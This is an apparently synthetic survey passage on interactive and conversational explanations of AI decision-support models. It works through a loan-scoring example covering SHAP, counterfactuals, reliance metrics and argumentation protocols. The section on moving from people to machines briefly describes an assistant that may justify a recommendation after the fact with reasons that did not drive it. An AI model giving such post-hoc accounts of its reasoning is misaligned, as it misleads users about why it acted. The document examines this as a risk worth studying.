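# Interactive and conversational explanations of AI models for decision support

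## Static explanations, interactive explanations and how success is measured

Banks, hospitals and courts use predictive models to advise loan officers, doctors and judges. A model trained on past cases takes in the facts of a new case and produces a recommendation, such as lending to a borrower or looking again at a scan, which the person then follows or overrides. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to trace how they reach an output, and they make mistakes, so the person needs a way to judge when to follow a recommendation. Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to provide this by computing a readable account of what drove a given output.

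A static explanation, the kind most systems offer, appears once in a fixed form, and the user cannot question or change it. The content of an interactive explanation depends on what the user selects, changes or asks. A conversational explanation is an interactive one given over turns of dialogue, whether the user picks questions from a menu or types them freely. When DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, formalised explainable AI (XAI) in 2017, it already treated generating explanations and presenting them through an interface as two stages of the work. In their systematic review *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) note that most XAI research still rests on researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

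Interactive explanations let people question a model's reasoning, which is meant to help them notice when that reasoning is bad. But the interaction may leave them more engaged and more trusting without making them better at spotting bad advice.

### One loan application, explained in several ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this model, with money in thousands:

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times \text{income} - 0.2 \times \text{debt} - 1.0 \times \text{missed payments} + 0.5$$

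The bank lends when the score is 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 14 and one missed payment scores 3.0 − 2.8 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.3, so the bank turns her down. A real credit model would have more inputs and usually no formula short enough to read, which is why people need explanations of it. The same kinds of explanation work on this simple model, where the reader can follow the arithmetic.

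A feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it moved this prediction up or down from a reference point. Here the reference point can be an average applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 0.5 missed payments, who scores 2.0. Each attribution is then the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value for that input and the average applicant's.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
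|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Debt | 14 | 10 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The attributions add up to −2.3, the change from 2.0 to −0.3. SHAP, a common attribution method based on cooperative game theory, produces attributions that add up in this way for any model. Roughly, it starts at the reference, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, measures how much the output changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. The order matters in most models, but not in the loan model, because none of its inputs alters the effect of another. The attributions also depend on the choice of reference. If the reference were another person with the applicant's income of 30, income would get an attribution of zero.

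A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, for which the model would give a different prediction. If the applicant cut her debt by 1.5, to 12.5, her score would be exactly 0 and the bank would lend. An extra 3 of income would do it as well, and so would a clean payment record, which would lift the score to 0.7. Income had the largest attribution, yet debt offers the smallest change in money. There is no contradiction here. The attribution measures how the applicant differs from the average, the counterfactual how far she stands from the threshold. (Finding the nearest change is trivial with a three-term formula and a real search problem without one.)

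Partial dependence plots leave out the individual. To draw one for income, an analyst sets every applicant's income to 20, averages the model's outputs, repeats this for 21, 22 and so on, and plots the averages. With the average debt and payment record above, the plot is a straight line that reaches the threshold at an income of 20. An individual conditional expectation curve is made the same way, but for one person and without averaging. The refused applicant's curve reaches the threshold only at 33, so someone who judged her prospects from the average curve would wrongly conclude that her income of 30 was more than enough.

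Another option is a rule called an anchor, a short list of conditions that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. For example, the conditions "income below 33, debt of at least 14, at least one missed payment" always lead to a refusal. Dropping the income condition makes the rule cover more people, but some of those who earn 33 or more are not refused, so a designer has to choose between a broader rule and one with fewer exceptions.

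All of these descriptions are true of the same model, and a designer with room for only one has to guess which the loan officer will need. The officer can't tell from any of them whether the refusal was a good decision, because they describe the model, not whether this applicant would repay. An officer who knows that the missed payment was the bank's own error has a reason to override the model, but no attribution would show that reason.

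### How much a user can do

Cappuccio and colleagues count free exploration, follow-up questions and extra detail on request as forms of interaction. It helps to sort these forms by how much control they give the user.

In the simplest form of interaction, the user chooses among explanations. An explanation dashboard is a screen where she can open the attribution, the counterfactual or the income curve. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave people deciding on loans a dashboard with five explanation methods. The user can see only the explanations the designers prepared, but she isn't shown all of them at once or limited to a selection someone else made.

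The loan officer has more control when she can change the inputs. In a what-if query, the user edits the case and the system returns the new prediction. She tries an income of 32 and finds that the score is still −0.1, then tries a debt of 12 and gets 0.1, an approval. The system's designers did not have to anticipate either question. She can also test her own suspicions, for instance that one late payment lowers the score as much as five thousand of debt. In this model it does, since each lowers the score by a full point.

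In a dialogue, the system translates the user's question into a query. The officer can ask why the bank refused the applicant, and then, "and if she had never missed a payment?" To answer, the system has to work out that "she" is still the same applicant, that the question calls for a what-if query and that the number of missed payments should be set to zero. A what-if screen could also have produced the answer, a score of 0.7, but the officer would have had to set up the query. He and colleagues argue that many users lack the background to benefit from a dashboard, or cannot put their need into a form that matches one of its methods, and that conversation might help them.

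Finally, the user may be able to correct the model. Suppose the officer objects that missed payments count for too much, and the developers halve that weight in response. The applicant's score rises to 0.2 and the bank lends. Unlike a what-if query, this correction also affects every future applicant, who now loses half a point per missed payment instead of a full point. Choosing, editing and asking leave the model unchanged, so any benefit must come through the user's judgement, whereas correction can improve or damage the model itself.

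### What studies count as success

Researchers who test these systems measure quite different things, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the next.

Engagement is how much people use an explanation, measured by minutes spent, panels opened or questions typed. Satisfaction is how content they say they are with the explanation, and perceived understanding is how well they say they grasp the model. All three are easy to collect, but they can rise even when a loan officer, for example, keeps approving the wrong applicants.

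Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 collected self-reported ratings alongside behavioural measures. The review included only studies with a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, so the wider literature probably uses ratings more heavily. It concludes that trust and confidence scores do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Ratings still give some information about behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they agreed with the AI's advice. This accounts for about 18% of the variation in agreement, which does not itself measure how well participants judged the advice.

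Simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on a new case, is a firmer test of understanding. An experimenter might show the officer an applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 20 and no missed payments, and ask what the model will do. She has just seen a debt of 14 contribute to a refusal, so she may well guess refusal, but the score is 1.0 and the bank lends. Perceived understanding and simulatability are kept separate because an officer can feel sure that she understands the model and still fail this test repeatedly. Experimenters also need to account for the base rate, because if the model approves 80% of applicants, someone who always answers "approve" will be right about 80% of the time without understanding the model.

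Being able to predict a model's output can help a person judge whether that output is right, although the two abilities are different. A loan officer who has learned that the model ignores the reasons behind a missed payment can predict its output in such cases and also has grounds to doubt it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work that associates the ability to predict an AI's behaviour with better reliance on it. An experiment is needed to check whether that ability improves reliance in a given system.

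Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 measured decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how this measure can mislead. If an AI is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no task, a person who cannot tell when it is right might still follow 70% of its recommendations. She is correct when she follows good advice or rejects bad advice, so her expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If she followed every recommendation, it would be 70%. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI more often will therefore raise accuracy, provided that the AI is right more than half the time.

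In another of their examples, two hypothetical explanations both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% when they are advised by the same AI, which is 70% accurate. With the first explanation, people go from following half of the recommendations to following 30%, all of them correct, so they follow 43% of the correct recommendations and none of the wrong ones. With the second, they follow 90% and reject only correct recommendations, so they follow 86% of the correct ones and all of the wrong ones. An experiment that measured only accuracy would miss this difference.

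These groups differ in discrimination, which here means following AI advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. This outcome bears most directly on whether interaction helps people or merely persuades them.

### Measuring whether people can tell

To measure discrimination properly, one would like to know what the person would have decided without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues get at this with a two-step procedure. The participant decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. Each of the three (first decision, advice, final decision) can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They discard the four in which the first decision and the advice already agree. If person and AI say the same thing from the start and the person sticks to it, nobody can tell whether the advice did any work. The remaining four are these:

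| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios measure how appropriately people rely on an AI's advice. Among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Among cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

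$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{under-reliance}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}}$$

Suppose the loan officer disagrees with the model on 20 applications. The model is right on 12 of them, and she switches to its answer on 9 of those. It is wrong on the other 8, and she keeps her own answer on 2. Her RAIR is 9/12 = 0.75 and her RSR is 2/8 = 0.25. The RAIR alone doesn't show that she also switches on 6 of the 8 applications where the model is wrong, so she follows its advice 75% of the time whether it is right or wrong.

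The sum RAIR + RSR − 1 measures this. Since 1 − RSR is the rate at which she follows wrong advice, the sum is her rate of following right advice minus her rate of following wrong advice. Medical statisticians rate diagnostic tests with the same formula, called Youden's index. Here it is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0, the score she could expect from switching at random three times in four.

The advice still helped her, raising her score from 8 of 20 to 11, though the model alone would have got 12. If she had held firm in 6 of the 8 bad cases while still switching in 9 of the 12 good ones, the sum would be 0.5 and she would have got 15, beating both the model and her unaided self. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the phrase "appropriate reliance" for results where the pair outperforms each member. Under the inequality they give for it, the AI errors the person catches must outnumber the good recommendations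 she rejects. She caught 2 errors and rejected 3 good recommendations, so she fell short, but catching 6 errors would have been enough. This inequality only guarantees that the pair beats the AI. To beat the unaided person as well, the switches that help must outnumber the switches that hurt.

Other common measures would not show what is wrong with the officer's 0.75. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. The officer's is 15/20, or 0.75, and would be the same if every switch had been correct. The definition of "over-reliance" also needs checking, because the result depends on the denominator. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides harmful switches by all disagreements, which puts the officer's over-reliance at 6/20, or 30%. Dividing by the cases in which the model was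 wrong gives 75%.

An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why both ratios are needed. They asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews with a model's advice, either alone or with the influential words highlighted, a static feature attribution. Half of the advice was wrong by design. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR 71.9%, so participants followed about 30% of the good advice and 28% of the bad, a difference of 0.01. This suggests that they were mostly just reluctant to follow advice, although the researchers read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, RAIR rose to 38.9%, at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR fell to 69.5%, a change well within chance. The difference between the shares of good and bad advice followed rose to 0.08. That may be a small real gain in discrimination, but the experiment did not test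 this difference, and each ratio was based on only about four cases per participant. Participants were also barely better than chance at the task, so they had little knowledge with which to judge the advice. Higher trust went with a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people follow more advice of every sort.

Explanations can push the two ratios in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports higher RAIR when explanations included examples than when they only marked features, but lower RSR than when people had no explanation. The RAIR result alone would make the examples look successful. A single pooled score also hides such opposing effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another.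 But their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people distinguish the two.

A positive sum does not necessarily mean that the explanation helped. People give up their first answer more readily when they feel unsure of it, and they may well feel unsure more often when it is wrong. That alone produces some discrimination, even if they ignore the explanation. The relevant measure is therefore the difference from a group that got the advice without the explanation.

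The two-step procedure also changes the behaviour it measures. People who have already committed to an answer may anchor on it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept RAIR low in their own experiment. Loan officers also rarely decide a case twice, so Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the one-step design, in which people see the case and the advice together. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used two or more steps. The one-step design doesn't record a first decision, so researchers can't tell whether someone judged the advice or merely agreed with it. An officer might be right 80% of the time, make her errors independently of the model's, and never look at its advice. In a one-step study, she would appear to follow 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, and so to tell them apart well. In a two-step study, her RAIR would be 0 and her RSR 1,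 because she never changes her answer.

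## Why explanation is thought to be a conversation, and why that might mislead

The expectation that dialogue will help people use a model's advice comes mostly from research on how people explain things to each other. Psychologists developed a theory of explanation as conversation in the 1980s and 1990s to describe this behaviour, and AI researchers adopted it later.

### How dialogue should help

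In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, which restates a theory he published in 1990, the psychologist Hilton (1991) argues that every why-question contains an unspoken contrast. He gives the example of why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. If the questioner means "rather than defeat Japan by conventional means", the answer is the lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. If she means "on Japan in 1945, rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer is that Japan had no allies who could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In his account, the explanation is whatever differs between the event and the contrast, and everything they share is background.

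The loan officer's question, "why did the bank refuse her?", works the same way. Suppose the officer is comparing the applicant with a man the bank approved that morning, who had the same income of 30 and debt of 14 but no missed payments, and so scored 0.7. The answer is then the missed payment, because nothing else differs. If the officer is instead thinking of last year, when the bank approved the same applicant with a debt of 8, the same other figures and a score of 0.9, the answer is the debt. Income is in neither answer because it is the same in both comparisons. It had the largest attribution in the static table because that table compared her with an average applicant. A system that can ask the officer which comparison she has in mind doesn't have to guess.

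An answer also has to suit the listener. Hilton borrows the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims for cooperative talk: say what you have grounds to believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear. Miller (2017) brought this work to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications. He concludes that people's explanations are contrastive, selected (they give one or two causes out of very many) and social (they depend on what the explainer thinks the listener already believes).

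Slugoski and colleagues tested the social part in *Attribution in Conversational Context*. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew either about George or about the circumstances of the fight, and they tended to pick a cause that the listener didn't know about. An explanation of why the applicant was refused should also depend on what the listener knows. A colleague who has seen her income and debt, and assumes a clean payment record, expects an approval, so he needs to hear about the missed payment. Another who knows her income and the missed payment needs to hear about the debt, since any debt above 12.5 brings the score below zero.

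Leaving out minor details may also keep people from underweighting the important ones. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, which Miller describes, people predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Irrelevant details about the student made both predictions less extreme. A screen with twenty attributions, most of them tiny, could similarly lead users to underweight the important ones. But when Kulesza and colleagues explained song recommendations to users, the users understood the system most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, even though these took more effort to follow.

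Hilton and Miller mostly describe an explainer who fits an answer to a listener. The idea of co-construction adds that the two people build the explanation together, and that what needs explaining may become clear only as they talk. At each step the explainer estimates from the listener's reactions what she understands, compares this with what she needs to understand, and chooses what to say next. Estimating her understanding is called monitoring. The help that follows is called scaffolding, a term from studies of adults helping children with tasks slightly beyond them. Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych found that pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors on a joint task as pairs who could, though the task did not involve explaining.

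Monitoring makes repair possible. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a hypothetical student who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same accurate explanation from an AI tutor each time. The repetition doesn't help, because she is misreading which term to isolate first. The loan officer might have a similar misconception. When told that the debt counted against the applicant, she replies that a debt of 14 is not much for someone with an income of 30. She evidently thinks the model weighs debt relative to income, but it subtracts 0.2 for every thousand of debt, regardless of income. A static explanation would leave that mistake uncorrected, because she would have had no chance to reveal it.

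### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has worked. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their procedure, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. People overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

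One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests they may. Someone who has become good at questioning a model through a chat window could easily mistake that skill for insight into the model. Ready access to answers may add to the effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that people may feel they already know whatever they can easily get by asking a search engine or an AI.

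The illusion occurs with explanations of AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave SHAP explanations in a spreadsheet-like interface to 40 people in moderated sessions and to 107 crowd workers. Participants felt they understood the model less once the researchers examined their understanding. The interface was not conversational, so the result does not show that dialogue makes the illusion worse.

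Dialogue might even cure this illusion. Mills and Keil (2004) point out in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults discover the gap in their understanding by giving explanations themselves. The usual chat interface doesn't prompt users to do this, because the user asks and the system explains. But a system could also question the user. Miller discusses the philosopher Douglas Walton's proposal for "examination dialogues", in which the explainer asks new questions to check the listener's understanding before ending the dialogue. So the illusion is a much stronger reason to worry about systems that only answer questions than about dialogue in general.

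A system that only answers questions also depends on the user asking the right ones. Suppose the officer suspects that the model gives too much weight to missed payments. She asks whether the missed payment counted against the applicant, and it did. She asks whether the bank would have lent without it, and it would. Both answers are true and relevant, and they convince her that she was right. The static table would have shown her that income and debt each counted for more than the missed payment. A system that follows the maxim of relevance leaves out this correction because she did not ask about income or debt.

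### When an explanation becomes an argument

The conversational theory is about understanding why something happened, but the loan officer has to decide whether to accept a recommendation. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar, whose work Miller reviews, illustrate the difference with the sentence "The water is hot because the central heating is on". This is an explanation to someone who has felt the water, but to someone who doubts that the water is hot, it is an argument that it must be. Decision support mixes explanation and argument. "The model refused her because of her debt" describes only the model and explains an output that nobody disputes, but the officer may hear it as an argument that the applicant is a bad risk.

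Thinking about reasons for a claim can be enough to strengthen belief in it. Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley gave people a psychological claim that was new to most of them, and asked some to list observations that could explain it and others to list observations that it could explain. Both groups rated the claim as more probable than did people who had listed nothing. An officer who spends several turns collecting reasons for a refusal may likewise become more convinced that it is right.

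A system that seems human could also sway users. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, propose that interactive explanations in natural language make a system seem more human. They suggest this affects whether users think it is trying to assist or persuade them, and in turn how far they rely on it. This persuasion account doesn't always predict more trust, because users who think the system is trying to persuade them may reject good advice along with bad.

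Users may also accept claims that nobody argued for. In an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, people who heard about a car accident from a neutral bystander later recalled false presuppositions in the account as facts, but people who heard about it from the driver did not. If users treat software as a neutral party, an answer beginning "because of her poor payment record" could lead the officer to assume that the record is poor without considering whether it is. The qualities that people like in explanations are also a doubtful guide for designers. Miller himself suggests that simple explanations, which people understand and accept, may build trust better than ones more likely to be true, but an officer needs to know when not to trust the software.

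Conversation is also slow. An officer who asks four questions about each of 40 applications, at 30 seconds a question, spends an extra 80 minutes. A static explanation that she can take in at a glance might serve her better in most of those cases.

### From people to machines

Even if people explain things best in conversation, it doesn't follow that a machine should. A human explainer watches the listener and has at least some access to her own reasons. Miller accepts that a machine would need equivalents of both, a "theory of mind" (a working picture of what the other person knows and wants) and a model of itself.

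Some monitoring of what a user understands is clearly feasible. EDGE, a system that Alison Cawsey built to explain complex principles in dialogue, asked users what they knew, inferred more from their requests for clarification, and chose its explanations accordingly. That was decades ago, and its evaluation was anecdotal and involved only a few people. A chat window that records only typed questions provides much less information than a person across a desk would have, because it misses frowns and the questions that people are too embarrassed to ask. There are also still few systems that explain through dialogue. For their review of dialogue-based explanation, *Beyond one-shot explanations*, Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025) began with 1,339 publications and found 15 that met their criteria.

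Access to reasons is the harder requirement. A chat window over a classifier is usually a separate program, and it can only obtain the reasons for a score by running something on the classifier, such as an attribution method or a counterfactual search. This works perfectly with the loan formula, and arguably better than asking a person, since people often give plausible reasons that did not drive their choice. With a complicated model, the answer is only as good as the method used. If the program composes a reply without running anything on the classifier, the reply has no dependable connection to the score.

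Mathur and Desai, who argue for conversational explanation, describe a traveller who asks an AI assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He is satisfied, but cannot tell whether those details shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to justify it afterwards. Mathur and Desai concede that users may trust such a reply too much because it is fluent and fits what they said earlier. Human conversation carries the same risk, but the listener can at least assume that the speaker was present when the decision was made.

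The theory also supports chat less than its advocates tend to assume. Miller notes that a user could ask questions by manipulating a visual object and get the answers visually. When the loan officer changes the debt to 12 on a what-if screen, she specifies her contrast exactly, without any dialogue. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, likewise combines conversational principles with the idea that explaining means asking and answering what would have happened if things had been different. The theory supports making explanations respond to the user, but it doesn't settle whether free text is the best way to do that.

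### Rival predictions

Both accounts predict that people will enjoy dialogue and use it, so measuring engagement or satisfaction can't show which account is right. They differ on whether dialogue helps people tell when the model is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the officer who disagreed with the model on 20 applications had a static explanation at the time. The table shows how her results might change if she could question the model instead. The figures are invented to show the pattern.

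| | Good advice followed (of 12) | Bad advice followed (of 8) | RAIR + RSR − 1 | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static explanation | 9 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Dialogue that informs | 10 | 3 | 0.46 | 15 |
| Dialogue that persuades | 11 | 7 | 0.04 | 12 |

Persuasion still raises the number of correct decisions, and it is detectable only when the advice is bad. If the officer noticed the persuasion and resisted it, she would follow both good and bad advice less often, and the sum would again stay near zero. A fair test also needs the static group to have the same facts available, because otherwise a gain might come entirely from the extra information.

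The conversational account predicts that people will spend extra time mainly on cases where something looks wrong, and that this time will improve their decisions in those cases. The extra time should also decrease with practice, because people who have learned how a model behaves are surprised less often and have less to ask. If dialogue mostly persuades, people who ask more questions will take longer without getting any better at rejecting bad advice.

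If dialogue informs people, their confidence should rise when their decisions are sound and fall when they are mistaken. Under both the illusion and persuasion accounts, confidence should rise for mistaken decisions as well. An experimenter can test further by having users rate their understanding, explain the model in their own words or predict its output on new cases, and then rate themselves again. Users who had really learned something should largely keep their ratings, while those under an illusion should lower theirs, as participants did in the study by Chromik and colleagues.

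## Formal argumentation and dialogue rules for machine explanation

People often hear an explanation of a recommendation as an argument for accepting it. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, treats explanations this way. It represents the reasons for and against a conclusion as a graph and supplies rules for determining which reasons to accept. A user who disagrees can add her own reason and see what changes. Researchers have also written rules for the conversation itself, such as who may make which move and when the exchange ends. Much of this work includes mathematical proofs, so its guarantees are precise, but they often cover less than they seem to.

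### Which arguments hold up

The most widely used model is the abstract argumentation framework, which Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The content of an argument plays no part in the calculation. Suppose the loan officer and the applicant have put forward three:

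- R: refuse her, because her income is low.
- J: lend to her, because she has a steady job.
- U: the income figure is out of date, because she has since had a raise.

R and J attack each other, since the bank cannot do both. U attacks R.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It is admissible if it also defends its members, meaning that whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, some member attacks that argument. An admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set is a preferred extension, and it represents a position that a reasonable person could hold.

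When R and J are the only arguments, {R} and {J} are both admissible because each argument defends itself by attacking the other. Both sets are preferred extensions, and the framework gives no basis for choosing between them. Adding U changes this because U attacks R and nothing attacks U. Nothing can therefore defend R, so no admissible set contains it. The only preferred extension is {J, U}, and the bank should lend.

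A more cautious method starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds whatever they defend, and repeats until nothing changes. The result is called the grounded extension. If R and J are the only arguments, it is empty, because each has an attacker. If U is included, the method adds U first and then J, because U attacks J's only attacker. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His example, a quarrel between two people from warring countries over who is blocking negotiations, has the same structure as R, J and U.

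The last argument in a dialogue need not be true. U is accepted only because nobody has countered it. If the bank produced a recent payslip showing no raise, the payslip would defeat U, and R and J would be deadlocked again.

### Adding support and strength

In Dung's framework, a weak objection defeats a strong argument if nobody answers the objection. Lending decisions usually involve weighing reasons, which requires numbers for their strength. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) lets arguments support as well as attack each other, and gives each one a base score between 0 and 1 for how strong it is on its own. A rule then computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

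One such rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, set out in two steps. The first step combines the attackers' strengths into one number, $v_a$, and the supporters' into another, $v_s$, each time with the formula

$$1 - (1 - v_1)(1 - v_2)\cdots(1 - v_n)$$

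or 0 if there are none. The second step moves the base score $v_0$ towards 0 or 1, depending on which side is stronger:

$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \ge v_s \\ v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a \end{cases}$$

Suppose the claim is "refuse", with a base score of 0.5, and the bank refuses if the claim's final strength is above 0.5. The applicant's low income supports the claim with strength 0.6, and her steady job attacks it with strength 0.4. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6, so the bank refuses.

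The applicant then objects, with strength 0.5, that the income figure is out of date. Her objection attacks the income argument, whose strength falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The job argument is now stronger, so the strength of the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.45, and the bank lends.

Any objection stronger than one third would have been enough, because an objection of exactly one third lowers the income argument to 0.4, the same strength as the job argument. Suppose the bank had a second reason to refuse, a large debt with strength 0.5. After the applicant's objection, the two supporters would combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, the claim would have a final strength of 0.625, and the refusal would stand. She could see from the graph that her objection about income had succeeded and that the debt was now the obstacle.

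DF-QuAD's combining formula gives ten supporters of strength 0.2 a combined strength of 0.89, which is reasonable if they are independent reasons but not if they are ten wordings of the same reason. The formula does not distinguish between these cases, so whoever builds the graph has to check for duplicates.

### Rules for the conversation

An argument graph shows what follows from the arguments but not who may raise them or when. A dialogue protocol specifies the allowed moves, the commitments that speakers take on (statements they must defend or withdraw) and the conditions for ending. In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, McBurney and Parsons credit Walton, the philosopher who proposed examination dialogues, with strongly influencing how AI researchers design such protocols. His dialogue system for explanation has an opening stage, an argumentation stage and a closing stage, and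 the examination takes place in the closing stage. The system sets separate conditions for the dialogue, for understanding and for success.

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) objected that such models were idealised and that nobody had checked them against real conversations. They coded 398 explanation dialogues from sources including journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question sessions and US Supreme Court transcripts. In the protocol they derived, a dialogue can open with a question, an explanation or an argument. After an explanation, the listener can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute opens an argument within the explanation, which resumes when the argument ends. The protocol leaves commitments undefined because the researchers could not observe them in transcripts.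 It also has no examination stage and relies on the listener's acknowledgement instead. This may be how people really talk, but it means treating "I see" as proof of understanding. There is good reason to doubt that proof, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things (the illusion of explanatory depth).

In a test of the protocol, 14 people played the board game *Ticket to Ride* on a computer, with an assistant that predicted the opponent's routes from his moves and gaze. A hidden person typed the assistant's messages. Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol, and the other five did not because a player began an argument before an earlier move had closed. However, the typist was following the protocol, so the assistant's half of each conversation fitted it by design. The test also did not measure whether players understood the predictions or used them well.

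*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2025) presents a stricter protocol, EQR, with a winner and a loser. The explainer opens with an explanation and must defend it. The listener's first move must be a question or a denial. After that, each side must answer, concede or reject the other's last move, and each turn must either put the opening explanation back in doubt or remove that doubt.

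In the loan case, the system might begin by stating that the bank should refuse the applicant because her income is low, which commits the system to that statement. The officer asks why 30 counts as low. EQR treats a question as an attack until someone answers it, so the refusal is now in doubt. The system answers that the average applicant earns 40, which restores the refusal. The officer concedes the point but must now raise something new or leave. She denies the opening explanation, arguing that the applicant has had a raise since the bank recorded her income. The system has no information about a raise, so it must concede and leave the dialogue, and the officer wins.

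If the system had held a recent payslip, it could have rejected her denial and attacked it. The officer could not then repeat that there had been a raise, since the protocol forbids the listener to reuse an objection that the explainer has defeated. This rule keeps the dialogue from going on forever, because it must end once the arguments run out, although a person typing freely can usually think of another. If neither side accepts the other's evidence, the dialogue ends in a draw, which Castagna and colleagues call a rational disagreement.

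They sketch a proof of their main theorem, that the explainer can win or draw exactly when the opening argument belongs to an admissible set in Dung's framework. The arguments behind a successful explanation are therefore consistent with one another and answer every objection that the listener raised. The theorem does not cover objections she did not think of. For example, an officer who has never heard about the raise loses the argument, even though the refusal rests on a wrong figure.

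A second theorem is that a winning explanation is exhaustive, selective, suited to the listener and successful in transferring understanding. The proof of the last property assumes that both sides share an understanding of the terms from the start. That assumption is doubtful for many loan officers, and the theorem can't show that an explanation taught them anything.

### When machine and user disagree

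An Explanation-Question-Response (EQR) dialogue tests a single explanation. In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023), the machine and the user each start with a private quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), a graph of arguments that attack or support one another, about the same claim. They then take turns adding attacks and supports from their private graphs to a shared graph that at first contains only the claim. Each side must add the other's arguments to its own graph but sets their strengths independently. The exchange succeeds when both sides are for the claim or both are against it.

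In one worked example, the machine rates a claim at 0.336 and the human rates it at 0.712, so they disagree. The machine then gives a further reason for its main objection. If the human assigns this reason a strength of 0.2, her rating falls to 0.648 and she still disagrees with the machine. At full strength, the reason lowers her rating to 0.432 and she changes sides.

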